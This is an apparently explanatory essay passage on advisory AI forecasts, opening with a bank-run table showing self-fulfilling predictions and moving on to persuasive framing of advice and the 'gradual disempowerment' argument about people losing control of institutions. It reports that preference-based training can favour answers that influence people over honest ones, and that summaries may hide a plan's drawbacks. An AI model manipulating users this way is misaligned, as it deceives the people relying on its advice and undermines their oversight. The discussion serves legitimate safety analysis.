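| Day | Published forecast | Depositors who have asked for their money by evening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 20% | 25% |
| Tuesday | 25% | 35% |
| Wednesday | 35% | 55% |
| Thursday | 55% | 85% |
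| Friday | 85% | 85% |

By Friday the forecast is exactly right, and the bank cannot pay because it has lent out most of its deposits. Without any forecast, only 5% of depositors would have asked for their money. Each update made the forecast look too cautious, so a reviewer checking the record might conclude that the system should have issued a warning earlier.

Ignoring the forecast doesn't protect a depositor, because she loses access to her money if enough other depositors believe it and withdraw. If she expects them to do so, withdrawing may be her best choice too, even if she doesn't trust the system herself.

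The example has three fixed points, at 5%, 15% and 85%. The one at 15% is unstable, since a slightly higher forecast starts a run and a slightly lower one calms people down. The other two are both accurate and stable. Optimizing only for accuracy would therefore give a system no basis for choosing between them, although the 5% forecast leaves the bank open and the 85% forecast destroys it.

Bengio and colleagues recognised this problem in their 2025 proposal and suggested asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Here the answer is 5%, which remains true when the system publishes it. But if, for example, bad news were already going to make 20% of depositors withdraw, publishing that figure would frighten others into withdrawing, and the forecast would be too low.

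The 2026 paper instead has the software around the Predictor choose among the fixed points, using explicit criteria that people can audit. The bank's regulator could require the software to prefer the forecast that does the least harm. This makes the choice visible, but the software is still choosing between outcomes, and whoever writes the criteria has power over the bank.

For some events, no public forecast can be accurate. If everyone avoids a beach when the forecast says it will be at least half full, and everyone goes when the forecast is lower, any published figure will be wrong. In such cases, the 2026 design would choose a forecast that is as accurate as possible.

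### Advice that persuades

People may also act on advice because of how a system presents it. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary may leave out a plan's main drawback or frame the plan as attractively as possible. The user can still refuse the plan, but this protects her less if she doesn't know what is wrong with it.

Training can encourage such framing. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that a common training method rewards language models for answers that human evaluators prefer, which can favour answers that influence people over honest ones. Scientist AI would get no reward for being believed. But a company that sells advice may well want its customers to follow it, and could train its system to get them to do so. The system would still only be recommending under the do-nothing test, but its operator would get much of what an agent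 could have obtained.

### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system deceived them or tried to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can therefore resist by withholding their cooperation, as well as by using their votes and legal rights.

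As AI takes over more of the work, institutions depend on people less. A firm or state that keeps people involved even when this is slower or more expensive risks falling behind one that does not. A company that needs few workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it, and a government that gets its revenue from such companies has less reason to listen to wage earners. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, yet people as a whole may be unable to reverse the result.

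Restricting AI to advice would slow this process, because institutions would still need people to carry out decisions, but it might not stop it. For example, a benefits office with 200 caseworkers might introduce a system that drafts every decision and keep only ten people to sign them. A human would still make every decision. But a minister who ordered the office to cut off payments unlawfully would need the cooperation of ten people instead of 200, and those ten may never have assessed a claim without the software.

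One objection is that good AI advisers would help people see the danger and prevent it. If the systems honestly serve their users, voters and officials could ask them which policies would preserve human control. The objection is serious because earlier generations had no such help. But knowing about a problem doesn't remove the pressure of competition. Every firm could receive the same warning and still expect to lose money if it were the only one to act.

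Others reply that people can delegate work without losing power. Shareholders rarely run their companies, but they still receive the profits and can replace the managers. The comparison is weaker for people who own little and whose influence came from their labour. Shareholders' rights also depend on courts and governments, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to become less responsive.

Another objection is that earlier technologies replaced much human labour while most people became richer and gained political rights. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that institutions still depended on human judgement after those changes, and might not after advanced AI. Their argument is a forecast about systems that could replace people almost everywhere, so evidence from today's offices can't confirm it. They propose tracking how far AI displaces human influence in the economy, culture and government,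 so that societies could respond while they still can.
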